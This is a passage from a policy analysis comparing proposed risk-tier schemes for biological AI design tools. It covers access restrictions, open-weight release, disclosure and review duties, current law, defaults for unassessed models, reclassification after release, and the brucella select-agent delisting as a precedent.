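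The variable-duty design also rewards hosting, because lighter checks mean less work for developers and fewer obstacles for users. The model stays at level 3, so nobody has to recalculate its grade when the release plan changes. But the reward is always one step, whether the host examines unusual requests carefully or hardly looks at its logs. Carter and Butchello make the API column conditional on "appropriate oversight" but leave hosts to work out what that means for each tool.

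### The case for counting release

The form of release matters partly because nobody can recall published weights. Chan and colleagues consider access control the most important safeguard, because monitoring use, screening outputs and withdrawing a user's access all require the developer to control the model.

Users can also remove safeguards built into the model itself, such as watermarks, screening systems, and tools that record how someone produced a design (Carter and Butchello). Carter, Wheeler and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools*, started from the hypothesis that managed access would be necessary to stop people removing such protections from open models. Later evidence mostly supports this hypothesis. Further training can restore some of the abilities that developers tried to exclude. Chan and colleagues describe a technique for altering weights that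 makes such retraining less effective, but informed attackers still recovered some of the restricted abilities. Chan and colleagues recommend the technique only as a supplement to other safeguards. Teran, in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, likewise considers safeguards on open-source AI models unlikely to be robust enough to prevent misuse.

The host of an API has more options. It can ask heavy users for extra verification, screen user inputs, and flag any use of a general-purpose tool to design something related to a high-risk pathogen. It can then contact the user or refuse to produce the output. Some participants in NTI's project suggested involving law enforcement when warranted. Carter and Butchello concede that many of these methods are underdeveloped, so for now a scheme that relaxes checks for API users relies partly on monitoring that hosts have not yet built.

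A few of their interviewees added that an API with basic checks on users could make it harder for chatbots and other automated systems to use a tool. But the framework requires no checks on API users at level 2, so its least restrictive option doesn't provide that benefit. A host could still limit the number of anonymous requests.

How much an API lowers the risk also depends on the kind of misuse. An attacker who needed thousands of designs, or needed to retrain the model, would have to use the API conspicuously, but one who needed a single prediction might get it with a request that looked just like a vaccine researcher's. A one-step reduction could therefore be about right for models whose misuse would be conspicuous and too generous for models that could be misused with a single request. Assessors could estimate how many requests a plausible misuse would take, and allow the lighter checks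 only where the host would have a realistic chance of noticing it.

### The case against a lower tier

Restricted weights can leak. Suppose an API prevents 90% of the harm, but each year there is a 5% chance that someone steals the weights and posts them online. If *q* is the chance that this has happened by a given date, and a leak removes all protection, the expected residual risk is

*R* = *I* × [(1 − *q*)(1 − *s*) + *q*].

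After five years, *q* is about 23%, and *R* has risen from 10% of the inherent risk to about 30%. These numbers are hypothetical, and the formula overstates the damage from a thief who keeps the weights private. But the example illustrates why a grade based on today's access may understate the risk over a model's lifetime, especially if the developer has poor security.

A developer may also choose to release the model's weights later. Companies change owners or run out of money, and an academic group may lose the one person who maintained its API. If the model had a low tier only because users reached it through an API, that tier would be wrong once the weights were released.

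Developers sometimes release different versions of a model in different ways. The developer of ESM3 offers it through an API and openly provides a smaller version for academic research. A scheme that counted availability would need to grade the two separately, because a grade for "ESM3" could refer to either.

Withholding a model's weights may limit access less than it appears to, because some developers who do so may still publish nearly everything needed to recreate them. Epoch AI found that about 58% of the models in its database share the code needed to run them and 46% share their training data, while fewer share their weights. An assessor should score a model released this way as almost fully available, unless training it is too expensive for most people.

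The most serious problem with a combined score is that people may take a low grade as evidence that the model can't do much. If capability and availability vary by the same amount and are uncorrelated, capability accounts for only half of the variation in their sum, and developers' release decisions account for the other half. A hospital might connect a low-graded model to other software, or a funder might ask for its weights to be published, without knowing that the grade depended on restricted access.

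Outsiders would also be less able to notice the mistake. In its spring 2026 review of the field, NTI observes that limited access may prevent some misuse but may also make it harder to see what the models can do. A powerful hosted model could therefore receive a low risk grade and little independent testing.

Residual risk also depends on other developers, because safeguards on a closed model achieve little once a comparable open one exists. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* makes this point about language models. If tiers measured residual risk, a closed biological model might have to change tier because a competitor published a similar one. That would be confusing, because people read the tier as a description of the model.

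The variable-duty design avoids most of these problems, because the tier describes the model and the duties vary with access. Someone who obtains the livestock virus model after a leak or a change of ownership can still see that it belongs at level 3. The design would be better still if hosts had to show that their monitoring worked before using lighter checks. A regulator could also ask developers of level 3 and 4 models to protect the weights to a stated standard, since the case for lighter checks on API users depends on the weights staying with the host.

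### What openness is worth

Restrictions can make it harder to reproduce results. A downloaded model stays the same for as long as researchers keep the file, but the host of an API may update the model or shut it down, and then nobody can repeat the original calculation. Carter and Butchello allow for this by treating reproduction, like peer review and further development, as a reason for full access.

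Developers may have limited freedom to restrict access because most scientific journals and many funders require researchers to make their data and tools openly available. Several people in NTI's case studies had negotiated with publishers over which parts they could release in full and which needed more careful management. A tiering scheme would be easier to follow if journals agreed in advance to accept managed access for models in the higher tiers.

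The effect on poorer institutions is harder to judge. A laboratory that downloads a model can adapt it to a local disease without asking permission or paying a host. But Carter and Butchello argue that "openness" and "accessibility" are different things, because an API can widen access by letting people use a model without running it themselves. Several interviewees pointed to Galaxy Hub, a shared site for bioinformatics resources, as an example.

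The argument is persuasive for scientists who mainly want predictions. It is particularly strong at level 2, where a scientist with no recognised affiliation might fail the check for the weights but could still use the API. It is weaker for scientists who want to build their own models, although some APIs let users fine-tune a model with their own data. Hosting also moves the computing bill from the user to the host. If the host recovers the money through fees, a poorly funded laboratory could have less access than before.

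Data on how people use these tools would help settle the question. In 2024, Carter and colleagues recommended studying how users access biological design tools and why they choose one method over another. The interviews behind the 2026 framework can't show how many scientists would gain or lose access.

### How developers release models now

Chan and colleagues report that the Global Risk Index found no correlation between tools' misuse-relevant capability and their availability, which suggests that developers do not usually restrict their most dangerous tools. Eight of the index's 13 red tools were fully open source.

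The finding is based on only 57 tools, so there could still be a weak relationship. Even if the measured correlation was exactly zero, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.26 to 0.26. The index also assessed only tools that looked state of the art, and leaving out the least capable tools makes a relationship harder to detect. Still, a strong tendency to hold back dangerous tools would probably have shown up.

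Some developers may have considered the risks and decided that open release would do more good. Others may have restricted harmless tools to protect a product. Both decisions would weaken any correlation between a model's risk and the restrictions on its release. But Chan and colleagues think that developers often release models openly by default, without a deliberate assessment. Epoch AI's figures on safeguards fit that explanation. Among the notable models in its database, 95% of frontier language models have documented safeguards, compared with 1.4% of biological models that are not language models.

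Regulators can't assume that an open model is harmless because its developer was willing to publish it, or that a closed model is dangerous because its developer withheld it. They would learn more by asking developers to record, before release, what harm the model could do if misused and why they chose that form of release. For a small academic group, this record could be a page or two, and writing it would at least make the group consider how to release the model while the weights were still private, instead of following a default.

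## What each tier requires, and how the schemes compare

Keeping a short record of the risks considered is about the lightest duty a scheme can place on a developer. The heavier duties are a capability assessment, managed access and a full review before release. Each takes more work than the one before and can catch dangers that lighter duties miss. Very few laws now require any of them for specialised biological models, so most of what follows describes proposals.

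### Four duties, from lightest to heaviest

Disclosure requires the developer to fill in a form, ideally before training, stating what data the model will be trained on, how much computing power it will use, how people will access it and what misuse the team has considered. A funder, journal or government office reads the form and decides whether to ask for more. This takes little effort and will catch a model whose danger is plain from its description, such as one trained on new measurements of a human virus, but not an ability that the developer overlooked or chose not to mention. If the form is incomplete, a funder could withhold money, or a regulator could put the model in a higher tier until the developer completes it.

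The form should require developers to describe what they did, because reassuring statements are easy to write. When Epoch AI surveyed papers on biological models, it counted a risk assessment only if the paper described an action, such as consulting biosecurity experts or analysing possible misuse. A statement that the benefits outweigh the risks did not count.

A capability assessment checks what the model can do. In the simplest kind, an expert reads the published results. In a fuller one, the developer gives a specialist access to the model, and the specialist runs safe benchmarks, such as predicting the effects of mutations. Developers could run the tests themselves, but they might choose flattering ones. An outside group or a government institute would be more independent but more expensive. Whoever runs them, the tests reveal only abilities that somebody thought to look for. A model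 that scores above the threshold would move up a tier, and its developer would take on that tier's duties.

Testing every model would produce many false alarms. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10 models in 1,000 are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the rest. It will flag 9 dangerous models and 99 harmless ones. If assessors first use disclosure forms to choose 100 models for testing, including 9 of the 10 dangerous ones, the same test will flag about 8 dangerous models and 9 harmless ones. This misses one more dangerous model, but it produces 90 fewer false alarms and requires a tenth as many tests. When dangerous models are rare, most tests will produce more false alarms than correct flags, which is a good reason to require disclosure before testing if disclosure is less expensive.

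Managed access adds checks on users. The developer submits a plan stating who may use the model, how the host will confirm their identity, what it will log and when it will revoke access. A funder or hosting platform approves the plan, and the host then judges each applicant, perhaps using NTI's four levels. These checks cost money for as long as people use the model. In return, the host may notice misuse that no test before release could have revealed, and it can suspend the user responsible.

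Carter and Butchello give working examples. GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences, requires users to register with an institutional email address and accept its terms. Microsoft and the biosecurity organisation IBBIS announced tiered access to data and tools from a study of weaknesses in DNA screening. Developers who want to copy these arrangements must write their own licences, because nobody has produced a standard one for biological AI tools.

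In a full review, officials evaluate the finished model before outsiders can download it. In *AI and biosecurity* (2024), a policy article in *Science*, Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues propose giving a US federal agency this power for a narrow class of models. The agency would test whether a model could plausibly make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or escape immunity and treatments. If a direct test would be risky, the agency could use a harmless substitute, such as checking whether an AI-controlled robot can make a benign pathogen unaided. Officials would set the threshold before testing, and for the robot test it might be the percentage of steps that AI fully automated.

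Under the proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues, reviewers would start with a presumption in favour of openness. If a model crossed the threshold, they could limit who may have it or require the developer to offer it only through an API. Bloomfield and colleagues don't estimate what the review would cost, but they want the agency to have enough money to work quickly and note that many AI tests now run automatically. Speed matters to academics because they can lose credit for a result if a competitor publishes first.

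Even a full review can become outdated if other people train the model further after its release. The developers of Evo, a genome model, left viruses that infect eukaryotes out of its training data. Within weeks of its release, other scientists had trained it further on viruses that infect people. Those viruses came from a benign family, but reviewers who had tested only the original weights would have missed the change. Before allowing open release, reviewers need to consider what other people could add to the model.

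### How much to make compulsory

Bloomfield and colleagues want their 2024 proposal to apply to companies as well as government-funded laboratories. Many developers had already signed a voluntary pledge, Responsible AI x Biodesign, to evaluate their models before release and to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. Two of the proposal's authors signed in support. Bloomfield and colleagues nevertheless argue that pledges are not enough, because academics have to publish quickly, often lack biosecurity expertise and have no standard way to assess the risk. Society does not rely on scientists' voluntary promises to protect people in medical trials or to handle live Ebola virus safely.

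The duty would cover only models trained on very large amounts of biological data with, for example, more than 10²⁶ operations, and models trained with less computing on especially sensitive data that is not widely available. Evo 2's training used about 2% of the example threshold, and Epoch AI puts the largest reported biology-specific training runs at around 10²⁴ operations. On those figures, no specialised model would reach the threshold, so for now whether the rule covered one would depend on its training data. The article's example of sensitive data is new data that links a virus's genes to its capacity for pandemic spread. The article does not specify how much computing a model trained on such data would need before the rule applied.

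In *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk* (2024), written for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Smith, Rose and colleagues recommend that the British government start with voluntary measures. The government would regularly review the scientific literature, consult experts and work out which tools are risky. It would also fund research into safeguards, such as tools that refuse inputs related to pathogens with high pandemic risk. Officials would write guidelines and ask developers to follow them, while investigating other ways to encourage compliance. Smith and colleagues don't yet recommend regulation because they think the risks and remedies are too poorly understood to decide what a law should cover. They also consider direct evaluation of biological tools impractical for now.

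GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* also begins with government reviews of published evidence, but GovAI is more doubtful about voluntary measures. The few companies that build the leading chatbots can plausibly agree on common practices, whereas biological tools come from many research groups in many countries, and nearly all the leading ones are open source. If governments decide that safeguards are necessary, GovAI expects them to rely heavily on legal requirements, perhaps including official approval before anyone publishes an especially high-risk tool. The one duty it would impose immediately is on DNA suppliers, who would have to screen every order.

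Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can test these models well enough to base a legal duty on the result. GovAI points out that testing a chatbot mostly means checking whether it can pass on dangerous knowledge that experts already have, while testing a design tool might create new dangerous knowledge. Testing with harmless substitutes avoids part of this problem, and the later experiments with viral proteins make evaluation look more practical than it did to Smith and colleagues. Even so, such results support a closer look at a model more than they support a ban.

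Literature reviews can help officials decide which kinds of model a law should cover, but preventing a dangerous release requires a duty that applies before the model is released. A rule limited to models trained on new, sensitive pathogen data would be a reasonable place to start, since it would affect few developers and they would know in advance that it applied to them.

### What the law requires now

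The Global Risk Index provides much of the assessment that Smith and colleagues had asked for, although their own think tank produced it with RAND Europe. RAND plans to continue the work through its observatory, which would publish summaries and give trusted governments the detailed assessments. CEPI is planning managed access for its vaccine platform. These efforts are all voluntary, and there has been much less progress on binding rules.

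The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models and certain high-risk uses. GovAI concluded in 2024 that the Act did not cover specialised biological tools. A general-purpose model must perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and even a broad biological model does far fewer things than a chatbot. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold more than four times Evo 2's total. Developers of systemic-risk models must conduct adversarial testing and report incidents, according to *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs*.

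The Act's high-risk category depends on intended use, and developers do not intend their tools for weapons. Biological weapons are not on the list of high-risk areas either, and GovAI found that the European Commission could not add a new area by itself. A future model that combined a chatbot's range with advanced biological abilities could still fall under the Act as a general-purpose model.

American developers have fewer federal duties than they had in 2024. The reporting rule for biological models above 10²³ operations ended when Executive Order 14110 was revoked, and the 2026 policy on dangerous research mostly excludes purely computational work. The federal government's general framework for managing AI risk is voluntary. GovAI's preferred duty is DNA screening, which the Belfer Center says does not bind the whole private market.

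California's SB 53 places obligations on large AI developers, but Manlangit and colleagues found that it is not specific to biosecurity and does not directly address protein design models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also targets frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it is unlikely to cover a university laboratory's specialised tool.

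Britain has no equivalent law. The government elected in 2024 promised to regulate the development of the most advanced AI but had not done so when *From Turing to Tomorrow* came out in 2025. Manlangit and colleagues reviewed four British documents in April 2026. Two of these, the biological security strategy and its progress report, recognise the risk from AI-enabled tools but create no enforceable duty. The other two are a general AI strategy and a voluntary code on cybersecurity.

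A university group that builds a specialised model in any of these places therefore probably has no AI-specific duty to assess it for misuse before publishing the weights. Laws on weapons, laboratory work and exports may still apply to what people do with it. China's Biosecurity Law does require risk classification for biotechnology research and development, but it is unclear how that applies to a project that only trains a model.

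### How few tools have safeguards

Without legal duties, safeguards depend on developers' own choices. In 2025, Villalobos and Atanasov reported that fewer than 3% of the more than 360 models in Epoch AI's biology dataset had safeguards, including data filtering, risk evaluations, refusals and access controls. The most capable models tended to have more safeguards. The figure of 3% of 375 tools (about 11) in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* very probably comes from Epoch AI.

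Epoch AI's newer survey covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Of these, 3.2% have documented safeguards, a slightly higher share than before, but over half of the models with safeguards are frontier language models. Across the rest of the database, the share is 1.4%, or about 17 models. About 11 used safety techniques after training, six filtered the training data and one filtered requests or outputs during use, so one model must have used two of these methods.

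Assessments are about as rare. Papers documented a risk assessment for 2.5% of all the models and a test of dangerous abilities for 2.3%. Excluding the frontier language models, about 12 models had an assessment and nine had a test.

These counts may be slightly low. A language model extracted most of the information, and people checked every entry that reported a safeguard, so they could correct false reports but would not have found safeguards the software missed. Papers may also leave out precautions that developers took. More importantly, most of the other models need no safeguards, so a low percentage doesn't mean they are dangerous. The share of higher-tier models with safeguards would be a better measure, but outsiders can't easily calculate it because Epoch AI withholds the safeguard details from the public database and provides them only to people with a legitimate interest.

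Managed access could still affect many models. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a blog post about the international report, claims that most biological AI tools are already open-weight, but Epoch AI found open weights for only about 23% of the models in its newer survey. People could recreate some of the others from published code and data.

### The schemes side by side

The table compares the main schemes. It leaves out the proposals by Smith and colleagues and GovAI, because neither sets tiers.

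| Scheme | Tiers | What it classifies | Measure | Cut-off | Duties | Who decides | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTI framework (Carter and Butchello) | 4 | Whole models | Misuse-relevant capability and three risk factors | Descriptions and examples | Checks on users, usually lighter for an API | Developer, ideally with experts | None |
| Global Risk Index (Zakaria) | 3 | Existing tools | Capability, maturity and availability | Composite score | None; sets priorities for follow-up | The index team | None |
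| Chan and colleagues | 3, with one rating in between | Capabilities | Capability, accessibility and consequences | Expert judgement | A suggested safeguard for each capability | The reviewers | None |
| Biosecurity Data Levels (Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) | 5 | New pathogen data | What a model could learn from the data | Type of virus, trait and data | Controls on access to the data | Lead scientist, then a committee or national board | Proposed law |
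| Pannu and colleagues | Top tier only | Models | Contribution to pandemic-scale harm | "Substantially" helps | Testing, then possible limits on release | Developers or governments | None |
| Know Your Scientist (Feldman and colleagues) | 3 layers of checks | Users and their activity | Institution's backing, outputs and patterns of use | Host's judgement | Vetting and monitoring | Institution and host | None |
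| *Science* proposal (Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) | 2 | Models | Computing and sensitivity of data | 10²⁶ operations, or less with sensitive data | Evaluation before release | Federal agency | Proposed law |
| Executive Order 14110 | 2 | Models | Computing and type of data | 10²³ operations for mainly biological sequence data | Reporting to the government | Commerce Department | Revoked in January 2025 |

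Only one row describes a duty that was ever binding, and it required reports, not safeguards. The proposals with the clearest cut-offs are also the ones designed as law. A developer facing a penalty needs to know whether a model is above or below the cut-off. Examples can be enough in a voluntary scheme, because a developer who is unsure can ask for advice or choose the more cautious level.

### Three models in eight schemes

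Suppose three university groups each plan to publish a model's weights:

- The **binding predictor** estimates whether two proteins will stick together. It learned from public protein structures, including some from animal viruses, and took 10¹⁹ operations to train.
- The **genome model** learned from public DNA sequences from across life, including animal viruses. It took 2 × 10²⁴ operations, and nobody has tested its designs in a laboratory.
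- The **assay model** predicts which variants of a dangerous human virus will evade immunity. It learned from new laboratory measurements, which also confirmed its accuracy, and took 10²⁰ operations.

Some of the placements below are guesses, because several schemes rely on judgement. Each model's data level is the highest level found in its training data.

| Scheme | Binding predictor | Genome model | Assay model |
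|---|---|---|---|
| NTI framework | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 4 |
| Global Risk Index | Probably green | Perhaps amber | Probably red |
| Chan and colleagues | Moderate | High | Moderate to high, or low |
| Biosecurity Data Levels | BDL-1 | BDL-1 | BDL-3 or BDL-4 |
| Pannu and colleagues | Below the top tier | Unclear without tests | Probably top tier |
| Know Your Scientist | No grade | No grade | No grade |
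| *Science* proposal | Exempt | Exempt | Evaluation |
| Executive Order 14110 | Exempt | Report | Exempt |

The assay model ranks as the most worrying under most of the schemes. The executive order would not have required a report on it, because its training used a thousandth of the computing that triggers one. Its rating under Chan and colleagues' scheme depends on whether someone classifies it as biorisk prediction or data analysis. Its data level depends on whether the measurements cover potential pandemic variants that evade immunity better than known natural strains.

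The schemes differ most on the genome model. The order would have required a report because the model is large, while the *Science* proposal exempts it because it is below 10²⁶ operations and its data is public. Carter and Butchello put it at level 2 because it has broad abilities but no laboratory validation. Chan and colleagues rate the ability to modify gene sequences as high risk even if a particular model does it badly. The model's tier therefore depends partly on how much weight an assessor gives to an ability that nobody has demonstrated.

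The binding predictor is nearly harmless, yet it shares a data level with the genome model because both learned from animal viruses. This is a side effect of using data levels to grade models, which is not their purpose. Bloomfield and colleagues would restrict only new data, so neither group would face controls under their actual proposal. Know Your Scientist checks people, so it gives none of the three models a grade.

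A regulator could reasonably ask the predictor's developers for a disclosure form and send the assay model for full review. The genome model is the best candidate for a capability assessment, because safe tests of its predictions about viruses could help determine whether it needs stricter treatment. The assessment would have to happen before its developers publish the weights.

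## Unassessed models and changes of tier after release

Most biological AI models have never been assessed, which makes them harder to place in a tier than a hypothetical model whose abilities are given. The Global Risk Index found 1,131 tools and scored 57, so scoring them all would take about 20 projects of the same size, and developers keep releasing more. Most models may never get a tier other than the default. A scheme also needs a way to change a model's tier when someone learns something new about it, which may happen after many people have downloaded the weights.

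### Three possible defaults

The simplest default is to place unassessed models in the lowest tier, treating each as harmless until someone shows otherwise. This suits the great majority of models and requires no work from their developers. However, the developer of a dangerous model can publish it before anyone assesses it, and has no reason to help an assessor.

A regulator could instead put every unassessed model in a middle tier and require checks on users until the model is assessed. Developers would then want to be assessed. But there are so few assessors that harmless models might wait for years, and the wait would be hardest on small academic groups. The regulator could also enforce the rule only against developers it can find, and GovAI notes that developers work in several jurisdictions.

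The third option is a provisional tier based on a short screen. The developer answers a few questions about the training data, the outputs, any laboratory validation and any connection to laboratory equipment, and a reviewer checks the answers. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience similarly argues for inexpensive risk assessments, because they can cover many tools and nobody has to pick a small group in advance for expensive testing. Picking that group is difficult because experts don't know which step in developing a biological weapon is hardest, and the hardest step may depend on the attacker's resources.

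Few of the published schemes state a default for models, but most imply one.

| Scheme | What happens without an assessment | Closest default |
|---|---|---|
| NTI framework | The developer sets a level from misuse scenarios, risk factors and examples | Short screen |
| Global Risk Index | The tool has no colour and no follow-up | Lowest tier |
| Chan and colleagues | The model's capability already has a rating, which context can raise | Short screen |
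| Biosecurity Data Levels | Data that fits no higher description is BDL-0 | Lowest tier |
| Pannu and colleagues | The model stays below the top tier until there is evidence of a substantial contribution to pandemic risk | Lowest tier |
| Know Your Scientist | The host checks every user anyway | Middle tier |
| *Science* proposal | Most models are exempt, but those above the compute or data cut-off must wait for evaluation | Lowest tier for most |
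| Executive Order 14110 | Developers below the compute threshold had nothing to report | Lowest tier |

The NTI entry describes a developer who follows the framework. Nothing stops a developer who ignores the framework from releasing a model openly, so in practice the default is still the lowest tier. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for advanced AI in general, is stricter. Access conditions within each tier depend partly on whether the system has passed the relevant dangerous-capability tests, so an untested system would start with narrower access.

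### When to restrict an unassessed model

Let *p* be the probability that an unassessed model is dangerous. Let *A* be the expected harm that a restriction would avoid if the model is dangerous, and let *B* be the benefits people lose because of the restriction. They lose *B* whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous. If the regulator leaves the model open, the expected cost is *p* × *A*. If the regulator restricts it, the cost is *B*. Restricting is therefore the better choice when

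*p* × *A* > *B*, or equivalently *p* > *B*/*A*.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 unassessed models are dangerous. Restricting a dangerous one avoids $10 million of expected harm, and restricting any model costs $200,000 over its useful life of five years. The cut-off, *B*/*A*, is 2%. Since only 1% of the models are dangerous, a regulator who knows nothing else about them should leave them all open.

A screen that costs $5,000 per model and flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones would flag 8 dangerous models and 99 harmless ones. The chance that a flagged model is dangerous is 8 in 107, or 7.5%, which is well above the cut-off. For a model that passes, the chance is 2 in 893, or about 0.2%. The regulator should restrict the flagged models and leave the rest open.

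| Default for the 1,000 models | Harm not avoided | Cost of restrictions | Cost of checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tier for all | $100m | $0 | $0 | $100m |
| Middle tier for all | $0 | $200m | $0 | $200m |
| Screen, then restrict flagged models | $20m | $21.4m | $5m | $46.4m |
| Screen, restrict flagged models for six months, then assess them fully | $20m | $3.6m | $10.4m | $34m |

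The last row assumes that each full assessment costs $50,000 and is always correct. The harmless models are released after six months, which removes most of the cost of restricting them. An end date therefore makes a provisional tier less expensive. The tier also leaves the decision open, whereas a release can't be undone. The 107 full assessments would still be nearly twice as many as the index team completed.

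Nobody knows the real values of *p* and *A*, but the decision doesn't require precise ones. With the other numbers unchanged, restricting flagged models and leaving the rest open is the right policy for any *A* between about $2.7 million and $89 million. Below that range, even flagged models should stay open, and above it, even models that pass should be restricted.

The screen's accuracy matters more. If it caught only 3 of the 10 dangerous models, the total in the third row would rise to about $95 million, hardly better than doing nothing. No one has published a catch rate for a screen of biological AI models, so an early task for any regulator would be to test the screen on tools that experts have already assessed.

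A regulator can also use the rule to decide when a stricter default makes sense. New measurements of a dangerous human virus in the training data raise *p*, and a possible link to a pandemic raises *A*. A model with both features could start in a high tier without being screened first. Some language-model companies have similarly applied stricter safeguards before tests showed that they were necessary.

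### Reasons to raise a tier

New test results are the most obvious reason to move a model to a higher tier. A developer may have tested the model only on harmless tasks, and someone else may later find that it does well on a worrying one. Similarly, if researchers make a model's unusual designs in the laboratory and they work, they have shown that the model is more capable than its developer could show at release, even though its weights haven't changed.

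Fine-tuned versions are harder to handle because there can be so many. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* describes how people fine-tune an openly released model, merge it with others, connect it to agents and post the results, which other people alter again. The original evaluation does not apply to these versions, and the developer may never hear about them. Bloomfield and colleagues cite an experiment in which a genome model became better at predicting immune escape after further training on a kind of data its developers had left out.

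If modifying a model gives it a dangerous ability, the modified version needs its own tier. Whether the original should move up too depends on how difficult the change was. If a graduate student could repeat it in a week with public data, the original already provides most of what is needed for the dangerous ability. If it took a large set of unpublished measurements, the concern is mainly the data and the new version.

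Connecting a model to an agent or an automated laboratory may also warrant a change of tier. The Frontier Model Forum defines agents as systems that combine reasoning with planning, memory and the use of outside tools, and that can carry out complex workflows independently. A protein design program that needs an expert to operate it may become usable by a novice once an agent runs it. The combined system should get its own assessment. The program alone should move to a higher tier only if it is easy to connect, since otherwise one laboratory's unusual setup could change the duties of every user.

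An attempt at misuse would be another reason for review. MAIAM takes a system's incident history into account when setting its conditions of access. But an incident may reveal more about the host's checks than about the model, so a reviewer should first find out which failed.

### Reasons to lower a tier

A model may turn out to be less capable than people feared. If independent laboratories make its designs and nearly all the designs fail, *p* falls. In the example above, a flagged model has a 7.5% chance of being dangerous. If it then passes a test that 90% of dangerous models fail and 90% of harmless ones pass, that chance falls to about 0.9%. This is below the 2% cut-off, so the model could move to a lower tier.

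A test used to lower a model's tier has to cover the ability that caused the concern. A model that is bad at designing enzymes may still predict viral mutations well. A developer who wants a lower tier also has an incentive to choose a test the model will fail. Reviewers could prevent this by agreeing on the test and its cutoff score before anyone runs it.

Better countermeasures, such as a new vaccine or more reliable screening of DNA orders, reduce the harm that misuse would cause. They justify a lower tier only if they work against what the model can help make. For example, a vaccine against today's strains is a weak reason to lower the tier of a model that predicts which variants will escape that vaccine.

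The case for restricting a model is also weaker when equal capability is already freely available, but the model is as dangerous as before. It would be clearer to keep the model in its tier and relax the duties that apply to it.

Developers could also abuse that exception gradually. If each new model is allowed to be 5% better than the last open one, ten releases in a row could produce a model 63% better than the original without any developer taking a large step. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend in capabilities has changed the right threshold for release. A regulator could also compare every new model with a fixed reference model instead of the latest open one.

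Lowering a model's tier should require stronger evidence than raising it whenever the lower tier allows the developer to publish the weights, because publication cannot be undone. If a model is moved up by mistake, a reviewer can move it back down, and the developer loses some months.

### When the weights are already public

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot correct or retire the copies on other people's computers, even if new tests put the model in a high tier. Under the open-weight framework, the response must therefore move to the wider "ecosystem" if a released model is reclassified into the framework's highest-risk category.

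Several organisations can still act on the new tier. A website that hosts the files could remove them or ask people to register before downloading. Carter and Butchello note that Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing AI models, can already require registration and a licence agreement. A funder could refuse to pay for a more capable version unless the developer manages access to it, and a journal could set the same condition for publishing a paper about one. The developer could also release the next version under a stricter licence.

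A new licence would not normally withdraw permissions that people already have. Carter and Butchello suggest releasing models at their lowest level under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and distribute the software. If a model released under that licence were later moved to level 3, its existing users could still legally distribute it unless a new law prohibited it.

These steps are most useful when few people have the files. An attacker who hasn't yet obtained a copy may give up if the main download page disappears, but a popular model will have copies elsewhere. Announcing the change could make matters worse by telling attackers which model to look for. A regulator might therefore notify hosts and funders privately and publish only the number of models that changed tier. But ordinary users, who might have secured their copies if told, would not learn of the change.

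### How brucella left the select agent list

The US government has long revised its select agent list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. In January 2025 it removed three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that cause brucellosis, a disease mainly of livestock and wildlife that people can also catch.

The health department's reasons, given in the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), were that brucellosis kills few of the people who catch it, rarely passes between people, and has available treatments. The agriculture department's reasons appear in *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2024), from its animal and plant health agency, APHIS. For the main *Brucella* species in cattle, the department noted that an attacker would need a high concentration of the bacteria to cause disease, that farmers have an effective vaccine, and that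 quarantine works.

Private citizens and animal health groups also told both departments that the rules for listed agents were holding up work on vaccines for wildlife, and the health department heard that fewer people were entering the field. Since 2018, the law has required the agriculture department to consider whether a listing would substantially harm research on the disease, and whether that harm would substantially outweigh the risk of leaving the agent off the list. This resembles comparing *B* with *p* × *A*, except that "substantially" favours keeping an agent listed when the two are close. APHIS (2024) said the removal would "greatly advance research on vaccines and diagnostics".

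The removal took effect nearly five years after the departments first asked for comments in March 2020, even though hardly anyone objected. Of the 335 comments that the health department received, 325 supported removing at least one species and two wanted to keep them. A government committee met seven times in 2020 to review the comments, and the formal proposal followed in January 2024. Most of the tools in the Global Risk Index were less than 18 months old when the team studied them, so a five-year review would usually end after researchers had moved on to newer models.

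The recommended containment for the bacteria is still biosafety level 3 after their removal from the list, and outbreaks in livestock must still be reported. An AI scheme could similarly stop requiring checks on a model's users but still require a record of its training data, or a host that watches for unusual requests.

Delisting is also easier to reverse than publishing weights. If brucella became more dangerous, the government could list it again and require laboratories to register their samples. The brucella case is a good precedent for giving reasons and weighing the burden on research, but a developer should therefore have to produce more evidence before its model moves down to a tier that allows open release.

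In the 2024 revision, the health department proposed moving Nipah virus to the stricter Tier 1 because of its high death rate, severe long-term effects and ability to spread between people. The agriculture department, which also regulates the virus, forgot to propose the matching change and had to add it to its final rule. If several bodies grade AI models, they will need one shared record of each model's tier to avoid similar mismatches.

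### RAND's observatory and calculator

RAND is building a Risk Index Observatory, based on the method of the Global Risk Index, that could supply some of the monitoring that reclassification requires. RAND plans automated web searches that would eventually detect new tools almost as soon as they appear. The observatory would give governments early warnings about rising capabilities and about sectors or regions where worrying tools are concentrated.

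The planned calculator would let developers estimate their own model's risk and would suggest voluntary safeguards. Neither the observatory nor the calculator seems to be in use yet. Zakaria presented the plans in January 2026, and in August RAND still said on its project page that it "is developing" the observatory. No public launch was apparent by early October.

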